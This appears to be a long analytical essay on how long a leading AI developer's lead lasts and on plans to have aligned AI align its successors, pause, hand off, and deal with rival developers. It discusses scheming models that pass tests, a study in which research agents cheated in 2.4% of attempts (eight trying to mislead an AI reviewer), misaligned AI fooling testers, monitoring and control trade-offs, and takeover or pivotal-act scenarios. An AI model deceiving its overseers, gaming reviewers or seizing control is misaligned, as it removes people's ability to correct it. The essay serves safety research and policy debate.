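Leads may be longest just after someone finds a new way to improve models. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, one laboratory makes a research advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did, copy it and catch up. The two long leads in Epoch's data fit this fairly well, since GPT-4 belongs to the first era and o1-mini and o1 opened the second. If the next big advance makes AI dangerous, the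 leader might have more than the usual seven weeks. Two leads are weak evidence, though, and GPT-4 had far fewer strong competitors than a new model has now.

The gap between countries has been wider than the gap between companies. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 came from the US, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. This matters for Plan C because rules that bound all American companies would also slow the leader's closest rivals. The nearest follower outside the rules would then probably be Chinese and about seven months behind. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such domestic regulation, but warns that it "will only go so far" if other countries carry on.

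### Why rankings may misstate the real lead

AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. *Model access for third parties* lists both as reasons why outsiders may have weaker models than the companies' own staff, and ranks non-release as the more severe. A public ranking could therefore make a leader look weeks ahead when it is months ahead, or the reverse.

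The gap between two public releases is an inaccurate measure of the lead if the two companies wait different lengths of time before release. It equals the gap between the finished models, plus the follower's wait, minus the leader's. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 nearly a year after GPT-4's release. If Anthropic had waited three months before releasing Opus (a made-up figure), the finished models would have been more than fifteen months apart. If both companies had waited seven months, the public gap would have matched the gap between the finished models.

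Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a more recent case. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that the company was testing the model, after a data leak revealed that it existed. A leaked draft announcement called it "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". On 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in its benchmark scores. Anthropic did not make it generally available, and the public had no model from the same family until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Epoch's data list an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so it is not among the 17 leaders.

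Those eleven weeks are longer than the median model's time at the top. Still, the hidden lead may have been mostly in cyber skills, because Fable 5 only matched GPT-5.5 Pro on the general index at release. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Fable 5 has the same weights as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 but more classifiers that block requests. The extra blocking may have lowered its index score.

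Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had another internal model, "Model 2", which appeared stronger than Mythos and which it did not plan to release. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, or about a month of progress. He suspects this is too low, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal model many general skills. Model 2 did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers.

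A developer can hold back a release without using up any of its lead. Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, so keeping Model 2 inside the company may have protected outsiders from it without giving safety researchers any extra time before the next model. A company that uses a strong model for its own research can even extend its lead without appearing any further ahead to the public.

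Secrecy also makes a lead hard to use. A leader knows its own unreleased models but can only guess at its rivals'. If it believes it is six months ahead but is really only two months ahead, a four-month pause will leave it two months behind. A leader that fears this will probably slow down less than its lead would allow. If AI speeds up research, the same period of secrecy will hide more progress. Three months of secrecy conceals about 3.5 points at the present rate of progress, and more than 10 if progress triples.

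### What shortens a lead, and what lengthens it

Theft could end a lead fastest. A follower that steals a model's weights doesn't have to reproduce the training, so it has the leader's capability as soon as it can run the model. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals a model's weights from the American leader. The lead time for the stolen capability would be almost zero, but the leader could pull ahead again because the thief would still need to learn how to build the next model.

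Leaked or rediscovered methods take longer to help a follower, because it still has to train a model. The 2026 leak reported by Fortune revealed a draft announcement, which is much less useful to a rival than weights or a training recipe. Followers often don't need leaks. According to SemiAnalysis, they study the products the leader sells, identify the important advances and reproduce them. A method that took the leader a year to find might take a follower much less time once the follower knows it works.

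A follower can also train its model on the leader's outputs, which researchers call *distillation*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copied material produces a real improvement on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology. This definition shows that Anthropic takes the threat seriously, but it doesn't indicate how many months a successful attack saves the follower. A model kept inside the company is harder to copy this way, which is one reason withholding it may preserve a lead.

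Developers sometimes give a lead away on purpose by publishing research. *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses an extreme version of this, in which everyone could see any training code or model design that an AI researcher can see, and run the same experiments. This would make rules for AI much easier to decide on and enforce, but the leader would lose much of its lead. That might be acceptable in Plan A, where an agreement holds everyone back, but in Plan C the leader needs its lead to make time for safety work.

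More computing power can lengthen a lead, because it lets a developer run more experiments and train larger models. Followers can catch up by getting more chips, sometimes illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade records can disagree for other reasons, but if the estimate is right, export controls have extended American companies' lead by less than one would expect from the rules.

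Companies also increasingly use chips to run AI agents that do research work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It also finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. These figures suggest that a company with better agents and more chips could use them to pull ahead. They don't measure how much faster research is going, since a researcher who spends twice as much on agents may get only a little more done.

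Suppose AI triples the leader's pace while the followers keep their old pace. In three months the leader makes nine months' worth of ordinary progress and the followers make three, so a six-month lead grows to twelve months of ordinary progress. If the followers then get equally good research tools, their pace triples too, and they can cover those twelve months of progress in four. The leader would have doubled the gap in capability, but its lead time would have fallen from six months to four.

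## The plan to have aligned AI align its successors

Human researchers can do only limited research in a lead of a few months, so plans for using such a lead tend to rely on AI to do the research. The leader would make one model trustworthy and have many copies of it work out how to align a more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next. OpenAI made this a public goal in 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build an automated alignment researcher. It disbanded the team a year later, but plans of this kind continued.

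Only the leader has to carry out this plan. The argument for it has five premises:

1. The developer in the lead is careful.
2. Its systems can do alignment research before they become too dangerous to use.
3. They are aligned enough for the developer to trust them with that research.
4. The work fits into the lead time.
5. Somebody can judge whether the results are right.

The plan works only if all five hold. If each had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of holding once the ones above it held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about a third.

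### From preparation to handoff

In the alignment roadmap published alongside *AI 2040*, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen apply the argument to Plan C, in which a responsible company has only the time that its own lead gives it. The roadmap, which they call a very rough draft, has four phases: preparation, use of AI labour, a pause, and handoff.

The preparation phase has already begun. It lasts until AI either speeds up the labour of AI research and development more than threefold or can do nearly everything that a fairly senior research engineer at an AI company did in early 2025. Until then, AI is too weak either to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.

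Next, the company uses its AI for safety work. Models at this level might be *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing their own goals while behaving well in tests, and they are capable enough to do real damage if so. They are also very useful because they can run experiments, build tests, create deliberately misaligned models for study, and help the company persuade governments to secure more time.

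Greenblatt and Larsen expect safety research to speed up less than capability research, because more of it is hard to check. In one estimate, they calculate the speed-up in safety labour by raising the speed-up in capability labour to the power of 0.6. When capability labour is 3 times as fast, safety labour is 3^0.6, or 1.9, times as fast. By the time AI outdoes the best human programmers, capability labour is 15 times as fast and safety labour 5.1 times. Safety research therefore accelerates but falls further behind, which gives the company a reason to stop training stronger models at some point.

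In the roadmap, the pause starts when the AI could take over both AI research and technical safety work, provided it were also aligned and had some narrow extra training. Larsen's 80% range for how much AI would speed up AI research by then is 5 to 100 times, so nobody can say in advance exactly when the pause should start. Waiting until then makes each month of the pause more productive because the AI does more research, but waiting longer would make the system more dangerous and harder to test. The company uses most of its remaining lead for the pause but keeps some because the AI will also need time after handoff.

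A company with an unusually long lead is an exception and could also pause earlier. So could one whose closest rival advances mainly by stealing its models. That rival would slow down whenever the leader did, so the leader would lose almost none of its lead by slowing down early.

At handoff, the AI takes over the work on its successors, the response to outside dangers such as reckless rivals, and the strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Larsen think AI at this level would manage the situation better than people, largely because it would work much faster. They fear that companies will instead refuse to hand over and keep training stronger systems until people can no longer follow what the AI is doing. Control would then drift to AI without anyone having checked that it was ready.

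Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of this plan. They still recommend it to a company with little time, and they expect that what companies actually do will be much less reasonable. Most of the alternatives they discuss need more time than such a company has. For example, emulating human brains on computers, so that people could think as fast as AI, might take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, though they have very low confidence in this estimate.

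### Whether a careful developer would follow the plan

The plan does nothing to make the leader careful. Greenblatt and Larsen assume a company that is willing to slow down for several months, but is still inclined to press on and accept a large risk of takeover to improve its chances of winning. If the actual leader is less willing to slow down than they assume, the slowdown won't happen.

One critic argues that a careful company would refuse to follow the plan at all, just as engineers would reject such a plan for a bridge. On this view, a company that intends to have AI solve alignment is admitting that it cannot solve the problem itself. It doesn't know how hard the problem is, and it proposes to stake everyone's survival on a technique that nobody has ever used.

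The usual defence is that some other company will build superintelligence anyway, with worse methods. This may be true, but every company in the race can say it about the others. The critic also complains that companies publish their alignment plans without calling them dangerous or saying that they would prefer everybody to slow down. This omission makes it harder for governments and rivals to agree on a slowdown, and so helps to create the situation in which the plan looks like the least bad choice. Greenblatt and Larsen do give the warning, but they are not building the models.

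### Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

Aligning a successor may take more ability than seizing power does. Greenblatt and Julian Stastny take this possibility seriously in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Some safety questions come with very little data, so an AI might need to learn from few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. If it could also train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, it might quickly become superhuman in most fields. In that case, the company's AI would reach a dangerous level of ability before it was good at safety research.

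They tentatively think AI can manage without learning quite so efficiently, because it can use more data and make up for its weaknesses with its strengths. The company can also choose which skills to train first. Extra training in conceptual research, where there is no quick way to tell a good answer from a plausible one, would let a less capable and therefore safer system do the work.

Companies may not work on improving their AI's judgment, though, because customers can't compare two models' advice about the next ten years as easily as they can see whether a program runs. Training data for such questions is also scarce. If outsiders do the work and publish it, trailing developers can use it to improve their own AI's research judgment, which would shorten the lead that the plan depends on.

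### Trusting the AI with the work

Greenblatt and Stastny argue that the first AI can be imperfect, as long as it is aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that surpass it in all three, without causing a catastrophe along the way. This is their answer to the plan's apparent circularity, since the company needs an aligned AI to find out how to align AI. They say that an AI which meets this condition is in a "Basin of Good Deference". Just as a ball placed anywhere in a basin rolls towards the bottom, an AI that starts in this one would lead to better AIs with each generation.

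Suppose, for illustration, that the first AI has eight serious flaws and each generation passes on half as many as it has. The next three generations have four, two and one. If each generation instead passes on 1.5 times as many as it has, they have 12, 18 and 27. The first AI is equally flawed in both cases and might score the same on most tests. Whether the number of flaws falls or rises depends on how good that AI is at finding and fixing flaws in a successor, including flaws it has itself.

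Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but uncertain how it works and how hard it is to enter. The post suggests aiming for an AI that matches the best human experts in safety research and strategic judgment, and stays that way through work that would take people decades. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that, with about one month of lead left, such an AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks.

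The 90% figure applies only after a good start, and getting that start is most of the problem. The figure therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the roadmap, where takeover is arguably the most likely outcome. The post also largely sets scheming aside, assuming somebody has dealt with it separately, although Greenblatt and Stastny consider it a large part of the difficulty.

The plan's circularity is hardest to escape when the AI might be scheming. A schemer would pass behavioural tests for as long as it believed it was being tested. Researchers can study models they have deliberately misaligned, but a model trained to act like a schemer may have little in common with one that became a schemer on its own. They can also use methods they have independent reasons to trust, such as keeping a model's reasoning in readable text so that it can't plan a deception unseen.

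Another precaution is to hand off alignment work to the weakest AI that can do it, since a weaker system should be worse at fooling its testers. This is probably right, but a more capable model might learn from fewer examples. People could then check each example more carefully and make fewer of the mistakes that teach a model to cheat.

An AI could also be unsafe without scheming. Its goals might differ from its developers' in a way that it would notice only if it thought hard about what its goals are. The plan requires the company to make its AI better at this kind of thinking, which could lead the AI to start scheming after the tests are over.

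If the company catches its AI scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen want it to reconsider how it uses the model, tell the public, and use the evidence to press governments for a slowdown. They think the company should also prepare for the possibility that governments do nothing and it keeps using models it suspects of scheming.

### Fitting the work into the lead

A company following the plan can use its lead to train stronger systems, to test and correct the ones it has, or to let them work. A September 2026 post in favour of early handoff presents a simple model of this choice. In the model, the company wants to minimise the sum of the risk that its own AI escapes its control and the risk that a rival causes a catastrophe first.

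More training makes the AI more capable, but also better at deceiving its testers. More testing lowers the chance of handing off to a schemer, but leaves the AI less time to deal with the rival. The company also has to decide how closely people should supervise the AI once it is working, since closer supervision catches more misbehaviour but slows everything down.

In the post's scenario, a rival is three months away from AI that can rapidly improve itself through better software. Preparing for this safely would take 25 to 125 years of ordinary intellectual progress, or 100 to 500 times the length of the lead. AI might conceivably provide such a speed-up. If it thinks 50 times as fast as a person, and going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AI ones multiplies progress by another 10 to 20, the combined speed-up is 500 to 1,000 times. Working around the clock would triple that.

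The AI can't work for the whole lead, however, because training and testing come first. If the work would take *R* times as long as the lead, and the AI has a fraction *d* of the lead to do it in, the required speed-up is *R*/*d*. If a third of the lead is left, a required speed-up of 100 to 500 times rises to 300 to 1,500 times.

This makes delay dangerous. Suppose the lead is 12 weeks and the work is 100 times as long, or 1,200 weeks. The company plans to give its AI four weeks of the lead to do the work, and has trained a model just fast enough to finish in that time. If testing then takes two weeks longer than expected, the AI has only two weeks left and can finish only half the work.

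| What has happened | Weeks left for the AI | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 4 | 300 times |
| Testing overruns by two weeks | 2 | 600 times |
| Training a stronger model takes another week | 1 | 1,200 times |

The model is now too slow, so the company trains a stronger one. Training uses up half of the remaining time, which doubles the required speed again, and nobody has tested the new model. The post warns against this runaway cycle, in which each delay forces more scaling and the scaling leaves even less time.

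The argument for early handoff depends heavily on the claim that the AI has to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people. At that speed, people couldn't check what it does, because understanding the research would take them about as long as doing it. The post's author guesses that good methods for helping people supervise AI might allow a tenfold speed-up, but not a hundredfold one. To go faster, the company would have to stop checking most of the work, which would be safer with a weaker AI than with a stronger one.

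But the author admits that the figure is an assumption with no particular basis. The work might take only ten times as long as the lead, in which case people might be able to stay in charge throughout. The model also has no equations, so it shows whether each choice raises or lowers the risk, but not by how much. And in the model, a catastrophe after one month is no worse than one after six, although a government might act or the rival might suffer a setback in those five months.

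Redwood Research gives a different reason to doubt that a company needs the fastest possible AI. People would need at least a few months to make handoff safe, and compared with that, it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as a person. If the first AI turns out to be too slow, it can study whether to build a faster one, and do so more quickly than people could. It might also gain more time, for instance by helping to negotiate with rivals, so the plan could still succeed even if the company's lead is too short at handoff.

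### Judging the results

An aligned, capable and fast AI could still produce alignment research that is wrong. People would be more likely to notice the errors when a test can show whether a solution works than when the best human experts disagree about what a solution would look like.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment that used AI on problems where a test can score each attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in a small open-weight model. Five Claude agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could not simply train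 the small model to copy a stronger one.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model got 60% on a test before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

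For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents had only one test to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. The methods also did not eliminate the faults. In two runs on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

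The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, in up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a direct comparison. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150. Still, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction, so current AI may not need much human guidance on problems like these.

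The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved methods. None of the caught attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. But the reviewer and the final judge of suspected cheating were Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, so they might have missed tricks that exploit a shared blind spot.

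Another experiment more closely resembles the successor plan. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version of Opus scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

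This is encouraging, but it is a small step. The two models are two points apart on Epoch AI's index, less than two months of progress at the recent rate. Sonnet was also optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Chen was on an Anthropic fellowship and Kirchner works at Anthropic, so the result is partly the company's report on its own models, although the researchers have published their code for the main study.

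Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 two questions that no test could score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers, chosen so that the answers would not be on the internet. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that analyses tables of data can detect that the data have changed in character. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

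They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Claude did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and its first ideas resembled the ones the authors had started with. But it dropped good ideas after tiny experiments and then committed to weak ones. On the personas question, it had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting its drafts, often for the reasons the authors later gave, and it added caveats instead of changing its approach. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

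Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers, as they point out, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But the grades were not close, and the researchers have released the reviews for others to check.

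So the same model did well when it could measure its progress by a score and badly when it had to decide for itself what was worth doing. Handoff depends on that kind of decision, because the AI would choose which problems to work on, notice when an approach had failed and judge when a successor was safe to build. Models released since these experiments are stronger and may do better. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow even on faults that tests can measure, because the harder ones may appear only after a model has worked for days, and each trial of a method would then take much longer than half an hour. Alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

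AI companies describe faster progress than the rejected papers suggest, but outsiders can't easily check their accounts. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, yet left this out of the 81-page system card. In September OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern. This claim is also self-reported, and a more experienced person directs and checks an intern's work.

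For research that nobody can check directly, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest testing the AI on questions that are hard for it to check but easier for people. An AI that knew only what people knew in 2005 could propose a strategy for AI, and people could judge it using what they know now. An AI could also design a rocket without being allowed to test one, and engineers could then build it. Or it could try to rediscover unpublished results, much as Claude did in the study of the two papers. Good results would show that an AI can reason well without feedback. The company would still have to assume that an AI that is right about rockets is also right, and honest, about how to align its successor.

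## What a leader with aligned AI can do about other developers

Suppose the plan for aligning successors succeeds. The leader's AI is aligned and does most of the company's research, but the nearest followers are only months behind, and nobody knows whether their AI will be aligned. In the five-developer example, total risk is still 35%, because the leader has dealt only with the risk from its own AI. Total risk falls to 8.7% if the leader also protects people from the other four developers' systems.

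Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap outlines four outcomes in which nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence: other developers adopt the leader's alignment method, the leader stays far ahead of them, governments restrict or stop them, or the leader disables their projects. Each outcome requires a certain amount of lead time and political support, and is feasible only if the *alignment tax* is low enough. This tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The table roughly compares the four outcomes.

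| Ending | Lead time | Alignment tax | Political support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers adopt the method | Enough for them to retrain before their models are dangerous | Must be very low | Little |
| Leader stays ahead | Must last until followers' systems no longer matter | Must be low enough for the leader to keep its pace | Little |
| Governments bind or stop followers | Enough to agree on rules and enforce them | Can be high if everyone pays it | A great deal, in several countries |
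| Leader disables rival projects | Enough to act before rivals can resist | Can be high once rivals have stopped | Possible without any, which is a large part of the objection |

### Giving followers the method

If the leader finds a method with a low enough alignment tax, Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors to use it, which would lead to many aligned AIs with different owners. If the tax stays high, competitors who are racing hard will ignore the method, and their systems will probably go rogue.

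The leader also has to share the method early enough for other developers to adopt it. If the leader is six months ahead and spends four of them finding and checking a method, its followers have two months to adopt it. If they need three months to retrain their models, they will finish a month too late. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests using AI to copy the best safety measures into trailing companies, academic laboratories and open-source projects, which might help. But the leader needs nearly everyone to accept, since a single refusal nearly triples total risk in the five-developer example.

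Even if every developer adopted alignment methods, people could still misuse AI, because each aligned AI would obey its owner. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Byrnes gives the pessimistic view that it would be very bad for a dictator to have a brilliant and loyal AI helper, and the optimistic view that the dictator's opponents would have such helpers too.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects that if developers build AGI that obeys particular people, and nobody then stops others from building it, more and more AGIs will be able to improve themselves without limit. In a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, he concludes that only non-proliferation, which keeps such AI in few hands, and a benevolent takeover are likely to work in the long term. If he is right, sharing the alignment method with other developers would only postpone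 the danger.

### Staying far ahead

A leader whose alignment method slows development too much for others to adopt can try to outrun them. But this alignment tax slows only the leader, so its followers catch up. Suppose the leader moves at three-quarters of its normal speed. A six-month lead would then be gone after 24 months. Before then, the leader must either reduce the tax or turn its lead into a lasting advantage. For the second option, Greenblatt and Larsen imagine a rapid advance in software, followed by one in physical technology.

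A developer with a large lead may not stay peaceful. *The Polarity Problem* calls a future shaped by one extremely powerful AI *unipolar* and one shaped by several *multipolar*. It starts from the premise that a power-seeking AGI that was powerful enough would keep other AI systems from gaining as much power. An aligned AI need not seek power for itself, but the people directing it would have the same reason to hold other systems back. A leader that feared what its followers were building, and could stop them, would find it hard to stay ahead and leave them alone.

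A leader that leaves other developers alone is assuming that their weaker systems can't do much harm. That assumption is more plausible for the risk of AI takeover than for the risk that someone uses AI to make a pathogen.

### Getting governments to bind or stop followers

Greenblatt and Larsen describe two versions of this ending. Governments could bar every company but the leader from building advanced AI, which would give the leader a monopoly that Greenblatt and Larsen call "regulatory capture". Governments could instead require every developer to use the alignment method despite its alignment tax. A high tax would then matter much less, because no developer would fall behind by using the method.

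Larsen also co-wrote *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries rather than creating a monopoly. In the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, economic growth still roughly doubles every year despite the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

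Governments rarely reach agreements within a few months, so the leader would have to use its AI to speed up the process. The roadmap suggests having AI demonstrate the risks to officials, look for secret projects and design better ways of checking compliance. One idea is a monitor that has full access to a rival's data centre but reports to outsiders only whether the rival has broken the agreement. This would let countries inspect each other without revealing their secrets. But it wouldn't make them want an agreement, and a leader's warnings about its competitors would sound self-interested even if true.

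An agreement could also fail after governments sign it. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* says the plan expects its treaty to collapse eventually, so the slowdown is mainly meant to let alignment research get ahead of other AI research. If so, the treaty has to last only until developers have an alignment method that is good enough and cheap enough for them to keep using in a renewed race. Another commenter objects that limiting giant data centres is not enough and wants to restrict the spread of AI research too, which would be almost the opposite of the openness the plan calls for.

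The disagreement is partly about how much computing power dangerous AI will need. If it needs huge data centres, inspectors can find them. Byrnes thinks human-level AI could probably run on a single consumer graphics chip if people knew the right algorithms. A permanent ban would then require stopping nearly all progress on algorithms or sending police from house to house to confiscate chips, and he considers either extraordinarily unlikely. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a delay of a few years, which Byrnes would welcome, other things being equal.

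### Disabling rival projects

In the roadmap's remaining ending, the leader stops its competitors by force or sabotage, or takes over the world. Only this ending could, in principle, work without the consent of any government or competitor. Some people call an action that ends the danger from rival AI a *pivotal act*. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use the phrase both for gaining permanent control of the world and for preventing any other AGI from gaining it in the foreseeable future, and thinks the second might be much easier. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know how using an AI to halt everyone else's research would work in detail, or whether anyone is working on it.

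One objection is that a private company has no right to shut down another company's lawful research that it considers dangerous, and that the public could not check its reasons for doing so. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* warns that if a powerful AI broke the law even slightly, the backlash might be so great that the AI could carry on only by taking over completely.

Such an act could also start a war. A government might treat an attack on one of its country's AI projects as an attack on the country, and nuclear powers are among the likely targets. Even before any attack, a state that expects a rival to disable its projects has a reason to strike first.

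If the act succeeds, it also concentrates power in a handful of people, or their AI, who can overrule everyone else, and nobody is left who could correct their mistakes. The plan also fails badly if the leader is wrong about its own AI being aligned. A misaligned AI that had fooled its testers would willingly disable its competitors, and its developers would be helping it take over. A mistake about alignment is also terrible in the other three endings, but here the leader has removed the systems that might have stopped its own.

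### Dropping out and giving safety research away

A leader can also drop out of the race and work only on safety, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation". The company would give its research to whichever developer eventually hands over to AI, and its sacrifice would show governments and competitors that it took the danger seriously.

They doubt, however, that competitors would successfully implement methods from outside. They warn that this doubt may be self-serving, because it gives a company that wants to stay in the race a reason to do so. They think dropping out is politically very unlikely, since chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. Yet they find it plausible that dropping out will seem obviously right in hindsight.

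If competitors can't or won't use the alignment methods of a company that has dropped out of the race, they may not use a leader's methods either, which also counts against staying in the race to find a method for them. A leader does have some advantages in teaching others, because it can show the method working on a more capable model and test it on systems like the ones its followers will soon build. But a company that stays in the race because it thinks nobody would adopt its research if it left needs another plan for dealing with its followers.

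In the five-developer example, if the leader drops out and none of the other four adopt its method, total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. That is slightly lower than the 35% if the leader stayed, used its method and did nothing for anyone else. If two of the four adopt the method, total risk falls to 1 − 0.99² × 0.9², or 21%. Staying in the race makes sense here only if the leader then manages to protect people or spread the method. The figures leave out any extra racing that the leader's presence causes, which would strengthen the case for leaving. They also assume that no new company replaces the leader if it leaves.

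### Strengthening the world's defences

The leader could leave other developers alone and make the world harder to attack. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, hopes that cautious developers can team up until they outnumber the incautious ones and can slow or stop them. He counts a developer as safe even if it was only lucky, or if alignment is so easy that everyone does it. Aligned AI of roughly human ability would help with alignment research, monitoring, and evidence that persuades careless developers, so a small lead for the cautious side could grow into a large one.

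Karnofsky hopes that voluntary standards, though imperfect, will spread. If several top companies adopt one, those that refuse may get a bad reputation and struggle to attract staff and customers. Governments may then copy the standard, and the US may press other countries to follow it. He admits that standards might instead slow down careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. His plan also needs a trustworthy company among the leading developers, and he says it is hard to get reliable evidence that a company's leaders will behave well. He discloses that he has a conflict of interest on that point because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

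Cautious developers who outnumber careless ones can protect themselves only if defence doesn't take far more resources than attack. If defence takes *k* times the resources of attack, the cautious side needs *k*/(*k* + 1) of the total resources to defend itself. That share is half when *k* = 1, 91% when *k* = 10, and 99% when *k* = 100. Karnofsky finds it plausible that attack has such a large advantage that catastrophe would follow even if aligned AIs greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, but he doesn't think this should be the default guess.

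Byrnes is more pessimistic. His reasons in a 2022 essay on defending the world include limited trust in good AGIs and the relative ease of attack. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, he also distinguishes two kinds of aligned AI, helper AIs that do what particular people want and autonomous AIs that do what they themselves think is best. He is "pretty strongly pessimistic" that people with helper AIs could defend themselves against a ruthless, power-seeking AGI, though he adds that he is no expert and that reasonable people can disagree.

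Having to wait for people slows helpers down. Byrnes thinks people often fool themselves about this by imagining AI under very close human supervision when they think about safety, and the same AI working at superhuman speed when they think about competition. AI may not be able to work that fast while supervised that closely. Competition also pushes people to supervise less, because those who let their AI make fast decisions for reasons nobody understands will gain on those who don't.

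A reader who replied to Byrnes sees less of a conflict. Making research 30 times as fast requires automating at least 97% of the tasks, since people can do no more than a thirtieth of the original work. But while an AI worked alone for the equivalent of months, other AIs could monitor it, people could check perhaps 1% of what it did, and the company could still turn off the server. Another reader thinks a person who steps in only at key points of a big plan would hardly slow the AI down. Such limited oversight might keep helpers competitive, although people who see only 1% of the work depend heavily on the AIs that monitor the rest.

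Byrnes considers autonomous good AIs much better defenders, because they could develop technology, copy themselves and improve themselves without waiting for anyone. They might also forcibly prevent others from building bad AIs. But he thinks people would lose control of the future within years, and the outcome would then depend on whether the AIs had good values. So the leader may have to choose between keeping control of its AIs and having AIs that can defeat bad ones. Byrnes has mixed feelings about autonomous AIs, and dislikes the idea of creating a new intelligent species that most people don't want.

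Better advice would not necessarily help either. Byrnes points out that many people who are wrong about something important won't ask an AI for its opinion. They may also ignore its answer or switch to a more flattering AI. The chief executive of a follower who doesn't believe in the danger could do the same with any warning from the leader's system.

Someone must also have the authority to use a defensive AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares defensive AIs to existing institutions. An AI run like a private security company could protect its clients but do little outside their computers. An AI police force could act only within its own country and only after another AI had broken the law. An AI army or secret service could act abroad but would risk escalation. An AI with the powers of a whole government might need a democratic mandate. If an AI took over by legal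 means, such as manipulation, the police would have no grounds to intervene. The owner of a dangerous AI might also refuse to let others stop it, either because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they want it to take over.

### Attack and defence in three fields

Defenders usually rely on several imperfect layers, hoping that each will catch some of what the others miss. If an attack has to get past three independent layers that each miss 20% of attacks, it succeeds 0.8% of the time. Defending against different kinds of attack is harder, because good defences in other fields don't matter if attack beats defence in one field and that is enough for a takeover. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "single domain theorem".

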